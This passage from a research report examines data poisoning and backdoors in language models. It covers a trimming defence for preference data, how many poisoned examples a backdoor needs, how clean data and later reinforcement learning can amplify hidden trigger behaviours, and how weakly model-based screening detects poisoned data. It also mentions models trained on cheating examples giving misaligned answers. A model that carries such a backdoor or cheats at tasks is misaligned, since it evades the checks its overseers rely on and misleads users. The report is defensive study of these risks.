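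The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data, with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. The table gives the KL divergence from a policy trained on the clean data, so lower is better. Soft trimming reduces the weight of the high-impact comparisons instead of removing them. In the second row, all three methods also include a quadratic penalty that keeps θ near the reference policy.

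| Attack | No trimming | Trimming | Soft trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the highest-impact comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Towards a policy the attacker chose | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Trimming removes most of the damage from the attack it was designed for, but only about 9 per cent of the damage from the targeted one. It also depends on the choice of K, because the guarantee fails if K is too low and the developer discards good data if it is too high. Yang and colleagues found that, with smaller attacks, the bias from the defence could exceed the harm from the flips. An oversized radius in DRO can cause a similar problem.

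### What experiments on poisoned data have found

The theorems measure an attack by the fraction ε, but experimental results are mixed on whether an attack's success depends on that fraction. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to preference data is proportional to the size of the data set. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

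Other results suggest that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, however much clean data there was. By contrast, the paper reports that Rando and Tramèr couldn't produce a backdoor that worked on all prompts when they poisoned less than about 5 per cent of the preference data in RLHF. Both patterns may be real, because the experiments differ in training stage and in the behaviour the attacker wanted.

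*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

More surprisingly, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data made a fixed set of poisoned examples more harmful. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no visible effect. They then added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, which reduced the poisoned fraction from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent. The model trained on this mixture answered in German, the unwanted behaviour, in 72 per cent of its responses to prompts with the trigger and in none of its responses to prompts without it.

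The same thing happened with a harmful behaviour, though less strongly. After training only on examples of cheating at tasks, under an instruction that asked for cheating, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When only 20 per cent of the examples in a training set of the same size were poisoned, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5 per cent.

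Their explanation uses ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients. The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data don't determine which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. The penalty favours the task, because the task is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. The behaviour therefore doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve the task. When the training data also include clean examples of the same task, the task alone can't account for the behaviour, and the model learns to associate it with the trigger. Robust training moved weight between correlated features for a similar reason.

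With n_p poisoned examples and n_c closely matching clean ones, the regression predicts that prompts with the trigger will produce a fraction

1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)]

of the behaviour, where a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists using the task and the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the prediction for 5,000 poisoned examples rises from 3 per cent to 76 per cent when they add 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain everything. In some of their experiments, a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues also used only small models and poisoned data they had built themselves, and they haven't tested pretraining.

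A model with a backdoor like this can still satisfy a guarantee about average loss. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the worst possible behaviour on those prompts raises the average loss on P* by at most a ten-thousandth of the maximum loss. The attacker can then send only prompts with the trigger, which is a distribution shift after training. Robust training on the poisoned sample is unlikely to prepare the model for this shift, because the examples with the trigger carry the attacker's labels. A model that has learned the backdoor has a low loss on them, so an adversary who reweights the sample has no reason to emphasise them.

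Later training can also strengthen a poisoning attack that looked harmless. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied poisoned fine-tuning data in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning with clean data and an unmodified reward, it succeeded 40 to 98 per cent of the time on inputs like those in training and 13 to 30 per cent on held-out tests.

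A developer who screens each data set separately, or tests the model only before reinforcement learning, could miss both effects. Screening with other language models didn't work well either. Even after Zhang refined those models' instructions, only 4.5 per cent of the cases they flagged were real.
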